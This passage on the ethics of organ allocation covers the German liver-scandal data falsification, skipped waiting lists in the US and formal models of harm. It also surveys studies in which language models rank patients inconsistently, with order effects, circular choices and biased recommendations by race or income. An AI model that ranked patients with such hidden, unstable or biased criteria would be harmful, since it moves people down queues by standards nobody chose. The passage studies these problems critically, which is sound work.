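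The simplest method was to report dialysis that never took place. Germany used the original MELD score, which included 9.57 times the natural logarithm of creatinine. Two dialysis sessions in a week counted as a creatinine of 4, whatever the blood test showed. For a patient whose real creatinine was 1, a false dialysis report added 13 points. If that patient had a bilirubin of 3.0 and an INR of 1.6, their score would have jumped from 16 to 29, putting them ahead of people much closer to death. Some doctors also listed patients with alcoholic liver disease who had not completed the required six months without drinking.

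Everyone these patients overtook suffered a loss from an execution error. The formula did what its designers wanted with the facts it received. But the overtaken patients had no way of knowing about the error, because their places on the waiting list would have been the same if the people above them had really been sicker.

The number of deceased donors in Germany fell sharply afterwards:

| Year | Deceased donors |
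|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,296 |
| 2011 | 1,200 |
| 2012 | 1,046 |
| 2013 | 876 |
| 2014 | 864 |
| 2017 | 797 |
| 2018 | 955 |

The decline began in 2011, before the Göttingen scandal became public, and reached its lowest point five years after the news. Many people still attribute the decline to the scandal, and the 16% drop in 2013 fits that explanation. In 2018, Kevin Schulte and colleagues found that the number of hospital patients who could have become donors had risen by about 14% between 2010 and 2015, and concluded that hospitals were failing to recognise and report possible donors. This makes public refusal a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the scandal, since intensive-care staff who had lost faith in the system might also have reported fewer donors.

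Surveys don't show the public turning against donation either. The Federal Centre for Health Education found that the share of people with a donor card rose from 22% in 2012 to 36% in 2018. But a 2012 law required health insurers to send their members information and donor cards, so the increase may reflect the mailing more than any recovery of trust. Having a card also doesn't necessarily mean that a person is willing to donate, because the card can be used to record a refusal.

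The regional court acquitted the Göttingen surgeon in 2015, and the Federal Court of Justice upheld the verdict in 2017. Prosecutors had charged him with attempted manslaughter in eleven cases, on the theory that pushing someone down the list could kill them, and with fatal bodily harm in three others. The judges were not satisfied that he had intended anyone's death. They also held that the six-month abstinence rule lacked a proper basis in statute, so breaking it could not support a conviction. The German Medical Association had written that rule, and it kept some people off the list altogether. One of the rules the surgeon broke was therefore of doubtful legitimacy itself. Lower Saxony later had to pay him about €1.1 million for earnings he lost while in custody.

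The reforms made breaches easier to find and punish, but didn't change which patients should get a liver first. Doctors from several specialties now decide jointly whether to list a patient, inspectors visit every programme at least once every three years, and staff can report suspicions confidentially. Since 2013, falsifying a patient's data to gain priority has been punishable by up to two years in prison. Parliament also required the federal health ministry to approve the medical association's guidelines, which gave them somewhat more democratic legitimacy.

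### Organs offered out of order

In the United States, organ procurement organisations sometimes skip patients on the ranked transplant waiting list, and they have mostly done so openly and recorded it. Often they call a hospital that is likely to say yes and let it choose one of its own patients. A *New York Times* investigation in February 2025 found that organisations had skipped patients in nearly 20% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, about six times the share of a few years earlier.

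The usual justification is that the organ would otherwise go to waste. Kidneys deteriorate on ice, and staff may have to work through hundreds of refusals. The federal Final Rule lets a hospital give any suitable patient an organ that would otherwise go unused. The organisations also had new reasons to hurry. Kidney lists had covered wider areas with more hospitals since 2021, and under a federal regulation, organisations could lose their territory from 2026 if too few of their organs reached patients.

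The justification for skipping the list depends on how likely the organ was to be transplanted otherwise. Suppose an organisation has 100 kidneys that each have a 50% chance of finding a taker through the list, and a 90% chance if staff call a willing hospital at once. Skipping the list produces 40 more transplants, but it also takes kidneys from 50 people who would have received them in the proper order. If the chance through the list was 5%, only five people lose out and the case for skipping is strong. If it was 90%, skipping saves the staff some work but produces no extra transplants. The organisation makes this forecast itself, under time pressure, and nobody can check afterwards whether the list would have found a taker.

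National figures don't settle whether skipping prevents waste. The share of recovered kidneys that went unused rose while skipping became more common, which suggests that it doesn't. But organisations were also recovering more kidneys from older and sicker donors, and without skipping the share might have risen further.

The losers are equally hard to count. The *Times* identified more than 1,200 people who died over five years after coming close to the top of a list and being skipped. That number is a good reason to investigate those cases, but it isn't an estimate of the deaths that skipping caused. Some of these patients would surely have lived with the organ, while others had surgeons who would have declined it.

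The OPTN knew about the problem before the newspaper did. In September 2023, its board told the kidney committee to reduce the number of unused kidneys, reduce the number allocated out of sequence, and consider official fast routes for those that are hard to place, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Update, Summer 2024* (2024). These aims conflict unless the fast route is part of the rule. With a published definition of "hard to place", a patient who is skipped would lose by a criterion that a responsible body had adopted in advance, rather than by one that each organisation makes up for itself.

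HRSA formally raised the issue in August 2024 and demanded a repair plan in early 2025, some months before it paused continuous distribution. In mid-2026, more than two and a half years after the board's resolution, the OPTN was still working on the repairs.

Some Americans withdrew from organ donation in 2025, probably because they feared for donors' safety. That July, federal investigators and the press reported that an organisation in Kentucky had continued preparing to recover organs from patients who showed signs of life. In the following week, about 170 people a day removed themselves from the national donor register, ten times as many as in the same week of 2024, according to the Associated Press. This explanation rests on the timing, and anger about skipped lists may also have contributed to an unknown extent.

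### What surgeons do with an offer

Even when an organisation follows the list exactly, the ranking determines only who is offered an organ. Adam, Bermea and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transplantation*, studied how doctors responded to these offers, using US records for hearts, livers and lungs from 2010 to 2020. On average, doctors refused an organ on behalf of more than ten patients before somebody accepted it, and they often refused without asking the patient.

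The researchers compared offers for Black and white patients after allowing for the quality of the organ, the patient's condition and priority, the year and the hospital. According to MIT, where several of them worked, the odds of acceptance were 7% lower for Black patients offered livers and 20% lower for those offered lungs. The relative difference in acceptance rates is slightly smaller. If doctors accept 10% of lung offers for white patients, odds that are 20% lower mean they accept about 8.2% for comparable Black patients. A gap of that size matters when it recurs with every offer. For all three organs, patients whose doctors refused an offer survived for less time than those whose doctors accepted.

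There was no such gap for hearts, but Black patients were more often listed at hospitals that refused many offers. Doctors were also more likely to accept an organ when the donor and patient were of the same race. This puts Black patients at a disadvantage because they make up a larger share of the heart waiting list than of heart donors.

The records don't contain the doctors' reasons. Prejudice could explain part of the gap, and so could a medical detail missing from the database. Adam and colleagues found that MELD and the older lung score left out some clinical factors that made Black patients harder to match, so surgeons' discretion may partly be making up for an incomplete ranking. The study's practical conclusion, that a better score won't produce equal access if later decisions keep favouring one group, holds either way.

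These refusals break no rule, because the OPTN lets hospitals decide whether to accept an organ, but patients rarely learn of them. Carla could read the whole lung policy and attend every public meeting about its weights without ever hearing that her surgeon had turned down three pairs of lungs on her behalf. She can't accept or reject a decision she doesn't know about. Hospitals could regularly tell each patient which offers they declined and why, which would cost little and might also make doctors think harder about their reasons.

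### Harsh rules and broken rules

Harsh published rules and breaches of rules seem to damage trust among different people. A harsh rule mainly alienates those it puts last. The polycystic kidney patient objected to the life-years plan because he could see what it would do to him. Ventilator users in New York were afraid to go to hospital because of guidelines that no hospital had yet applied. Honest publication seriously damaged their trust.

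There is little sign that such rules drive donors away. After the kidney rule of 2014 openly gave the best organs to patients with longer to live, the number of deceased donors in the United States rose from about 8,600 that year to about 9,100 the next. Comparing the United States with Germany can't show how much a breach reduces donation, because drug overdose deaths were increasing the supply of American donors, and German hospitals were reporting fewer donors for reasons that had little to do with the scandal.

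The argument that breaches are worse is that they undermine people's reasons for accepting the rule. Ben may accept a rule that puts him second on condition that it binds everyone. If Ana's doctor falsely recorded that she was on dialysis, that condition has failed, and Ben has lost his reason for accepting his place. Patients who did well under the rule also have reason to doubt it, since a false record may next time move someone below them ahead. The breach also affects donors, who can't choose the recipient and have only the rule to assure them that the organ will go where it should.

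How to restore trust depends on whether a harsh criterion or a breach damaged it. A body with a harsh criterion can change it, as American states did when they rewrote their triage plans, or defend it better. After a breach, patients need inspections and records that someone outside the hospital can check, because a kinder criterion won't help those who doubt that anyone will follow it. Strict enforcement can also do harm. If the OPTN stopped every departure from the list before it had an official route for hard-to-place kidneys, some usable kidneys would be discarded, and the patients who could have received them would go without because everyone followed the rule.

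## Can limits on harm be written into the objective?

Following a rule strictly doesn't prevent losses, so a designer might add "do no harm" to the system's aims. That maxim suits a doctor who has one patient and can compare the treatment with the illness, but it gives no guidance to a system whose every decision leaves somebody out. Suppose Ana and Ben both need a liver and only one is available. If harm is measured against getting the liver, every choice harms somebody, and the instruction forbids everything. If harm is measured against a world without transplants, discarding the liver harms nobody, so the instruction permits discarding it as well as using it.

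A more modest aim is to limit how much harm the system does, and to whom. Designers need a definition of harm that a computer can apply to do this.

### Harm as falling below a default

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern offer such a definition. They describe a situation by a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. One variable is the outcome, and each outcome has a utility for the person concerned, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The model also contains a default utility, *d*, which works as the baseline. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

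1. The utility of the outcome is lower than *d*.
2. Some other action was possible, and taking the actual one instead of it caused this outcome instead of a better one.

Testing the second condition means changing the action in the model and seeing what happens to the outcome. Other facts can be held fixed as they actually were, which matters when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Batman dies of a heart attack an instant before a cannonball would have killed him, and the heart attack still harms him.

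The default separates harming people from merely failing to benefit them. A waiter is worse off when a diner leaves no tip than when the diner leaves one. In the United States, where waiters count on tips, the default is a tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In much of Europe the default is no tip, so the same act harms nobody, even though the causal model and the money are identical.

In the earlier triage example, suppose that whichever of Greta and Iris gets the last ventilator lives (utility 1) and the other dies (utility 0). Greta arrived an hour before Iris, but the hospital gives the ventilator to Iris, and Greta dies. The second condition holds because Greta would have lived if the hospital had chosen her. Whether the hospital harmed her therefore depends on the default. If the default is no treatment, *d* is 0 for Greta, her utility is no lower than that, and the hospital has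 not harmed her. If the default is first come, first served, *d* is 1 and the hospital has harmed her.

Whether an action counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of the paper's examples, a self-driving car steers into a fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, the fence and the crash. Bob adds a third, in which the car warns him and lets him steer. Beckers and colleagues count an action as strict harm only if the alternative would not have been worse for the person, so Bob has suffered strict harm on his own list of options but not on the manufacturer's. Greta's family could similarly argue that the hospital should have looked for a ventilator elsewhere.

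### Degrees of harm

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extend the definition to amounts. If *u* is the utility of the actual outcome and *u′* that of the best outcome the other actions would have caused, then

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*)

The formula uses the smaller of *d* and *u′* because nobody can do better than the available options allow. Suppose a waiter can expect a $20 tip on a $100 bill, each dollar is worth 0.01, and Alice has only $5. If she leaves $1, the harm to the waiter is 0.04, not 0.19, because she could have left at most $4 more.

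The table gives the total harm to Greta and Iris under three defaults.

| Default | Iris gets the ventilator | Greta gets it | Nobody gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First come, first served | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both survive | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A system that minimises total harm behaves differently in each row. With no treatment as the default, it has no reason to use the ventilator. Beckers and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier definition by Jonathan Richens and two colleagues, under which a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. With first come, first served as the default, the system always chooses Greta, so the default becomes the allocation rule. With survival for both as the default, it avoids waste but can't choose between the two women. Minimising harm adds nothing to the moral view used to set the default.

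The choice also changes the amount of harm attributed to ordinary treatments. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 20% of patients dead, but doctors prefer the first drug. Richens and colleagues compare each drug with no treatment, so the first harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, those it kills who would have recovered by themselves. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare all the options. By their definition, the first drug harms 16% of patients, those who die although the second would have cured them, and the second harms 20%. By both definitions, the first drug is less harmful, which fits the doctors' preference.

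A well-chosen default can rule out some monstrous policies. In one example, five patients each need a different organ to survive, and a healthy man called Billy walks past the hospital. Maximising total utility favours killing Billy for his organs. Beckers and colleagues answer that if everyone's default is to continue in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms no one. This works only if the default for the five patients is to die without a transplant. If their default is survival, leaving Billy alone does five units of harm and killing him does one, so a system that minimises harm would kill him. Whether a hospital harms Greta by taking away a ventilator she is already using also depends on the choice of default.

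### A value that nobody wrote down

Any of these calculations protects only what the designers thought to include. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens when an objective leaves something out. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, a system can increase one attribute only by reducing another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The designers give the system an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the system keeps increasing its score on that objective for as long as it can.

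Their first result is that if the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as any of an omitted attribute remains, the system can trade a little of it for a little more of an attribute that the objective includes.

Suppose a kidney programme is meant to provide *x*, the years of life its transplants add, and *y*, access for people in remote areas. Both use the same scale, and the total value is *x* + *y*. Limited resources keep *x*² + *y*² at or below 100. The programme starts with *x* at 6 and *y* at 8, and its designers tell the software to increase *x* without mentioning *y*.

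| Years of life, *x* | Remote access, *y* | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.0 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The total rises slightly at first, so an early review would conclude that the software was working well. The last step adds one unit of *x* and destroys 4.4 units of *y*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a service that recommends online content. Their model had four attributes, including advertising revenue and community well-being, and the total eventually fell below its starting point no matter which two the objective included.

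Their main theorem is stronger. It gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete objective eventually pushes the total below any given level. The conditions are roughly that pushing any attribute far enough makes the world either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. A transplant list meets the second condition only in part, because access for remote patients can't fall below zero transplants. That limits the damage, though a whole group could still get nothing. The model also assumes that the system can always trade an omitted attribute for a listed one. The UK liver score left out every year of life after the fifth, but some young patients still received livers through it, since a patient who gains many later years may also gain most of the first five.

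Remote patients can lose even when the objective includes them. If the programme counts *x* three times as heavily as *y*, the best point is *x* = 9.5 and *y* = 3.2. Access has fallen by more than half, but it stops falling where gaining one more unit of *x* would mean giving up three units of *y*. Somebody chose that rate and can defend or change it. If the objective omits *y*, nobody has chosen a rate, and the software will give up any amount of *y* for any gain in *x*.

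Designers may give a factor zero weight deliberately, as with waiting time in the US lung score, or accidentally, because data were missing, as with the sixth year of life in the UK liver score. Neither factor appears in the software's formula, so a reviewer can distinguish the two cases only from a record of what the designers considered.

Better drafting can't remove the problem entirely. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares objectives with commercial contracts, which almost never cover every possible event because foreseeing and describing them all is too costly. The parties sometimes leave gaps on purpose, expecting a court with better information to fill them later. Boards that review exceptions for individual patients similarly fill gaps in a transplant formula.

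Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to have the system hold every attribute the objective omits at its present level, so that any gain by the stated objective is a real gain. It is hard to protect something nobody has listed, and this remedy does little for a good that is already fully used. In the example, if *y* stays at 8, *x* can't rise above 6. The other remedy is to revise the objective repeatedly, putting in the attributes that currently matter most for the resources they use. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Using both remedies together, with a well-chosen pair of attributes to trade at each step, leads to the best possible outcome in their model. Reacting that quickly is hard in practice, as the slow repairs to the US lung score and the UK liver score show.

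### Four rules and four different plans

Once designers know which groups and values to protect, they can protect them in several ways. Suppose a kidney programme serves 100 patients in a city, 100 in small towns and 100 in remote areas. The table shows how many in each group would get a kidney under today's policy and under four possible replacements. The totals differ because more kidneys go to waste on long journeys under some plans.

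| Plan | City | Towns | Remote | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70 | 45 | 25 | 140 |
| A | 85 | 60 | 10 | 155 |
| B | 50 | 75 | 25 | 150 |
| C | 45 | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| D | 68 | 50 | 26 | 144 |

A weighted sum with equal weights selects A, the option with the most transplants. The sum doesn't limit how badly one group may do, and under A, transplants for remote patients fall from 25 to 10.

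A floor sets a minimum for every group, and the programme chooses the plan with the highest total among those that meet it. The choice is sensitive to the level of the floor. The programme chooses B with a floor of 20, D with a floor of 26 and C with a floor of 27. No plan can meet a floor of 46, so the designers also need to decide what the programme should do when no plan meets the floor.

Strict priority to the worst-off selects C, because the worst-placed group does better under C than under any other option. C produces 20 fewer transplants than A and five fewer than today's policy. A milder version gives the worst-off extra weight but not absolute priority. The programme then chooses B if each kidney for a remote patient counts as one and a half, and C if it counts as two.

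A cap on individual loss compares each patient's chances with their current chances. If nobody's chance may fall by more than ten percentage points, only D is allowed, because city patients would lose 20 points under B and 25 under C, and remote patients would lose 15 under A. The cap protects people from sudden changes, but it protects unfair advantages equally. For example, a strict cap on other patients' losses could have blocked part of the correction to Black kidney patients' waiting time.

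Beckers and colleagues suggest a softer protection. Their method sums everyone's harm and adds a penalty if the average harm within some group exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin. The designers must name the groups beforehand. If every available plan exceeds the margin for some group, the penalty applies to all of them and the choice depends on total harm.

### Bounds on going against people's preferences

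Anyone can check a bound on four plans by reading a table, but a system that makes thousands of different choices needs a more general method. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* for systems that repeatedly choose between two options, such as two patients who need a kidney. They assume that people's preferences are linear, meaning that each person values an option as a weighted sum of its features.

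Suppose the features are the years of life a patient would gain and the years the patient has waited. In one case, the first patient would gain ten more years than the second but has waited four fewer, so the difference between them is (10, −4). The system chooses the first patient with probability *p*. Its impact is that difference multiplied by (*p* − ½), averaged over all the cases it will meet:

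*ψ* = average of *α* × (*p* − ½)

Here *α* is the difference in features. Subtracting ½ makes a coin toss the baseline. If *p* is 0.9, the impact in this case is (4, −1.6). Compared with a coin toss, the system has moved towards years of life and away from waiting time.

A person's welfare is the sum, over all features, of the weight they give each feature times the impact on it. Jonas and Kira are two invented members of the public. Jonas gives a year of life a weight of 0.2 and a year of waiting a weight of 0.1, so his welfare is 0.2 × 4 − 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.64. Kira's weights are 0.05 and 0.3, so hers is 0.05 × 4 − 0.3 × 1.6 = −0.28. By this measure, the system benefits Jonas and harms Kira.

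If the system simply maximises their combined welfare, it always chooses the first patient, and Kira's welfare falls to −0.35. A harm bound sets a floor under each person's welfare. With a floor of zero for both, the system has to toss a coin in this case, because whatever pleases Jonas displeases Kira. A looser bound might let each person lose up to 20% of the most they could have gained. Kira could gain at most 0.35, so her floor is −0.07, and the system may choose the first patient up to 60% of the time.

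The bound applies to average welfare over all cases, so gains in some cases can offset losses in others. Suppose that in half of the cases, the first patient would gain only one year more than the second and has waited five years less. Jonas and Kira both prefer the second patient in these cases. If the system always follows their preference here, Kira's average welfare is about 0.19 even if the system always goes against her in the other half, so a floor of zero does not reduce Jonas's welfare.

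Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the impacts a system can achieve form a convex shape, with no dents or holes. Each person's welfare is linear in the impact, so a floor on that welfare cuts the shape along a flat plane. Finding the best remaining point is then a standard problem that computers solve well. The same method covers floors for groups and priority to the worst off. A floor of zero is always possible, since the system can toss a coin for every decision.

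They also show that the best solution under harm bounds is the one an ordinary weighted sum would select if it gave more weight to the people held at their floors. In the kidney example, a weighted sum selects plan D, as the cap did, if city patients count five times as much as town patients and remote patients count six times as much. A board would find a cap of ten percentage points much easier to explain than those weights.

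The method depends on how strongly people feel, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that people gain nothing by lying under rules that count only which option each person prefers. That guarantee does not extend to the harm bounds, which depend on how strong those preferences are.

The team tested its methods on people's real choices in four areas. In two of them, the dilemmas on the Moral Machine website and ratings of chatbot answers, people often wanted opposite things. In kidney allocation, they disagreed mostly about how much a feature should matter and much less about whether it should count for or against a patient, so following a randomly chosen participant's preferences lost only a limited part of the achievable welfare. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to base kidney policy on public opinion, but such agreement could easily leave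 disputes like the one between Jonas and Kira, who both count longer life and longer waits in a patient's favour but rank the patients differently.

The demonstration of harm bounds used the chatbot ratings from 2,387 people. Maximising total welfare and the usual way of training chatbots on pooled ratings both left some of these people worse off than random choices would have. With the bounds in place, nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped as the floor rose. A small number of people at their floors accounted for this drop.

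"Harm" here means that the system acts against a person's stated preferences about how it should choose, not that it refuses them a kidney. Kira could be harmed in this sense even if perfectly healthy. A 64-year-old patient who believes that kidneys should go to the young may lose one to a 30-year-old and die with a high welfare score, because the system did what he thought right. A floor on this kind of welfare protects people's say in the policy. To protect patients, the designers would have to replace opinions about fair allocation with what each patient stands to gain or lose, and model how the system's choices change those prospects.

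### Protecting regions that share their organs

Okada's model of pooled waiting lists concerns patients' prospects, and it limits harm through a participation constraint, under which no region may end up worse off than it was with its own list. In one example with two regions, region 1 supplies five times as many organs as region 2. Region 1 has equal numbers of high-benefit patients and low-benefit patients, who would benefit half as much from a transplant. Region 2 has the same number of low-benefit patients as region 1 but five times as many high-benefit ones.

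A shared list that maximises total benefit puts region 2's high-benefit patients ahead of region 1's low-benefit ones. So many organs leave region 1 that its average falls well below what it was with its own list. The table, calculated from Okada's figures, shows each group's chance of a transplant with separate lists and under two kinds of protection.

| Group | Separate lists | Shared list, each region protected | Shared list, each group protected |
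|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, high benefit | 40.0% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| Region 1, low benefit | 26.5% | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| Region 2, high benefit | 3.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
| Region 2, low benefit | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Protecting each region keeps region 1's average benefit unchanged, but the region's low-benefit patients lose more than a third of their chances. The average doesn't show this loss because the region's high-benefit patients gain enough to offset it. Protecting all four groups prevents the loss but reduces the total benefit by 4.4%. Even then, some members of a group could lose without lowering the group's average.

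The shared list can use a lottery to protect each region. When low-benefit patients in region 1 register, a draw places 46% of them above region 2's high-benefit patients and the rest below. The draw happens only at registration, so staff can work from a fixed list when an organ arrives. But two people with the same illness in the same town would have permanently different priority because of that draw.

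Okada also fitted a simpler model to US kidney figures from 2023. In this model, a single national list produced 2.58% more transplants than eleven separate regional lists, but left four regions worse off. With participation constraints, the gain was the same and no region was worse off. The constraints didn't reduce the gain because this model values every transplant equally, whoever receives it.

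The figures illustrate how regions could lose and are not a forecast. Okada assumes that all organs are of one type, that every patient has the same 20% chance of matching, and that all patients leave the list at the same rate. Even without these simplifications, regions can share organs without making any region worse off, since a shared list can always copy the separate ones. The guarantee also covers only long-run averages. A region that gives up an organ today is compensated with another later, perhaps after some of its patients have died.

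Regions may not deserve this protection. The constraint treats residents as entitled to keep their region's present supply of organs. In the United States, it would probably conflict with the Final Rule's limits on considering where patients live. Supporters could reply that a region that loses too much may leave the system or stop trying hard to find donors, which would harm patients everywhere.

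### Who sets the bound?

Someone must choose a baseline and a limit before the mathematics can be applied. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing the default and expect reasonable people to disagree about it. They regard this as a strength because the model makes the source of a disagreement visible. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that choices such as the floors "concentrate power in whoever sets them" but don't say who should set them. Okada takes the separate lists as given.

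People who do well under today's policy will want it as the baseline, while those who do badly will want a baseline of equal chances. A transplant body that chooses the baseline after seeing who gains from it can justify almost any plan as harmless. Choosing it earlier helps, preferably through the kind of fair process that Gabriel and Keeling propose for an AI system's principles. However, a fair process could still settle on different baselines in different countries.

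A limit on harm also causes losses. In the kidney example, plan D respects the cap and provides 11 fewer transplants than plan A. City and town patients who would have received a kidney under plan A go without one so that remote patients don't lose too much. The board that adopted the cap intended that result as much as the cap itself, and it owes the city and town patients a justification too.

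## What happens when a language model ranks the people?

A board that caps losses has to write down a number, and the patients who lose by it can ask the board to defend it. A hospital could avoid setting a number by giving a language model two patients' files and asking who should get the kidney. The model would answer, probably with reasons, but nobody would have decided how much each factor should count.

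The model's priorities come from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model's answers resemble its training text and score well with graders. None of those numbers is a weight for age or urgency. Neither the developer nor the hospital decided how much a year of waiting should count for a kidney patient.

If the model puts Ben ahead of Ana, it is hard to say whether Ana's loss was intended. The hospital knowingly adopted a procedure, but a loss is intended only if somebody adopted the criterion behind it beforehand. The Seattle dialysis committee had a similar problem, because it listed factors without deciding which way they counted. A language model is easier to test than that committee, since anyone with access can give it the same two files a thousand times, change one fact each time, and estimate how much each fact affects the ranking.

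Such an estimate is never complete, because twenty yes-or-no facts allow about a million different patients and 550 billion pairs of them. A formula with twenty weights settles every pair. The estimate also describes what the model does, which may not be what anyone wanted. The hospital could publish the estimate and adopt it as policy, which would make losses under it intended. But the hospital would then have a formula and wouldn't need the model to decide.

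### Whom do the models choose?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models choices that people had already made in earlier studies. In one experiment, each choice was between two patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 people generally put age first, but they could favour the older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

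A hospital that switched from one of these models to another could therefore reverse the order of a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker without anyone voting on the change. The models' answers also varied less than people's. About 17% of the human answers in a related experiment went against the majority, while no model listed departed from its own usual answer more than 6.2% of the time. A formula is just as uniform, but people can read it to see whom it favors.

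These models hardly ever chose to flip a coin when they had the option. A year later, newer models mostly asked for a random choice in a different test. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning. The models were asked which of two patients should get a kidney when one of them used to drink heavily, smoke or take drugs. Of the people who answered the same question, 67.6% gave the kidney to the patient without that history. The models chose that patient 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it.

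On a five-point scale, the models rated patients almost exactly as responsible for the behaviour as people did (4.43 against 4.42). But they rated letting the behaviour decide who gets the kidney as much more unfair, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2025 results to the scenario, in which the two patients are otherwise identical and the behaviour makes no medical difference.

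A transplant body that had adopted a rule about drinking, as Germany's did, would have a problem if its software disregarded the rule, even if many ethicists would agree with the models' choices here. A hospital could also easily miss exceptions to this pattern. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with no bad habits. Claude Haiku, without reasoning, randomised every kidney case but gave 85% of hip replacements to the non-smoker, perhaps because the hip scenario described smoking as a risk to recovery.

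Mahmud Omar and colleagues looked for less defensible influences in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025). They took 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, and gave nine models 32 versions of each, changing only a label for race, income, housing or another social characteristic. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often for patients labelled as having high incomes.

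The models judged one patient at a time and had nothing to ration, so we can't tell from the study who would have lost a bed. The effects also ran in more than one direction. A recommendation for urgent care could move a homeless patient up a queue, but each undeserved step up moves somebody else down. If a hospital wants to rank patients by medical urgency and the order changes with their income, a specification error harms the patients who are moved down. Newer models may respond differently, so the hospital would have to repeat the test with every update.

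### Does the answer survive a rewording?

A formula gives the same scores regardless of the order in which files are read. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is also true of language models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models which of two short stories about wrongdoing was morally worse, such as one about an act of cruelty and one about an act of disloyalty. The stories were divided into six groups by severity, and each model saw every pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the model's ranking of wrongs, or the way it failed to produce one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

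Averaging can hide the effect of file order. Suppose a model chooses Ana 90% of the time when her file comes first and 30% of the time when Ben's does. The average is 60%, so an evaluator might report a mild preference for Ana, even though the order of the files would usually determine the choice. When Wasson and colleagues averaged their results, four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings that went into it.

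In 24 of the 60 sets of answers, the model's majority choices were circular. Suppose a model ranks Ana above Ben, Ben above a third patient, Leo, and Leo above Ana. No set of weights can produce this, because a formula gives each patient one score and the highest score wins. If the hospital compares Ana with Ben and then the winner with Leo, Leo gets the liver. If it starts with Ben and Leo, Ana gets it. The patient who enters the comparison last wins, which no patient could reasonably accept as a criterion.

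These stories weren't about patients, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Hosseini and colleagues found more stable answers in their kidney cases, where changing the random option from "flip a coin" to "leave it to chance" made no difference. A hospital would therefore have to test its own questions.

Changing what a question asks can matter more than rewording it. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models and 150 people a scenario in which four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure, and each participant judged one pirate's share. The models matched between 55% and 67% of the individual human answers, and the larger reasoning models did no better than small ones. Most models were also stricter than people, rejecting shares that many people found acceptable.

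Han and colleagues then examined the written reasoning of three models. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models often checked whether it was a fair fraction of the whole, or whether another pirate had done better. When asked whether to swap with someone, they mostly considered only their own gain, unless nobody had reason to envy anyone. The pirates have no illnesses and no claims based on need, so the figures don't carry over to hospitals. But a model might rank patients by a different standard if a hospital asked "Can Ben safely wait?" instead of "Should Ben go ahead of Ana?", and the person who wrote the question might not know that its wording had determined the standard.

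### A simulated liver committee

Researchers at Toronto's University Health Network gave language models the narrower medical task of deciding whether a patient should go on the waiting list at all. They built a committee of AI agents with roles such as surgeon, liver specialist, cardiologist and social worker, and tested it with data on about 8,400 American liver transplant candidates from 2004 to 2023. The results appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in April 2026.

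UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* reports that the agents correctly identified 98% of the patients who should not get a transplant. They predicted whether a transplant would bring a survival benefit with 92% accuracy at six months and 95% at one year. The 98% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had created simulated patients with conditions that automatically rule out a transplant. The survival figures need to be compared with the accuracy of approving everyone. If 93 of every 100 recipients live for a year, a committee that approved all of them would be right 93% of the time.

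The records also don't show how long people whom a real committee refused would have lived with a transplant, only how long recipients lived after one. An AI committee could therefore repeat an old mistake about whom to exclude and still score well.

Unlike choosing between Ana and Ben, this task has a stated aim, and later events can partly show whether it was met. Ana and Ben would presumably both be accepted, and the agents would have no influence over who comes first. The agents' mistakes mostly involved cancer or complicated medical histories, and some were refusals of patients whom doctors had accepted. A patient refused at this stage loses out before any published weight is applied and never appears in the waiting-list figures.

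### When every claimant has an agent

Patients may also use their own AI agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for everyone with teams in which each person had a separate agent. In one setting, urgent patients call a fully booked clinic during the morning, and fitting one in means moving a routine patient to another time. The agents succeed if they book the urgent patient before a deadline and rebook the routine patient.

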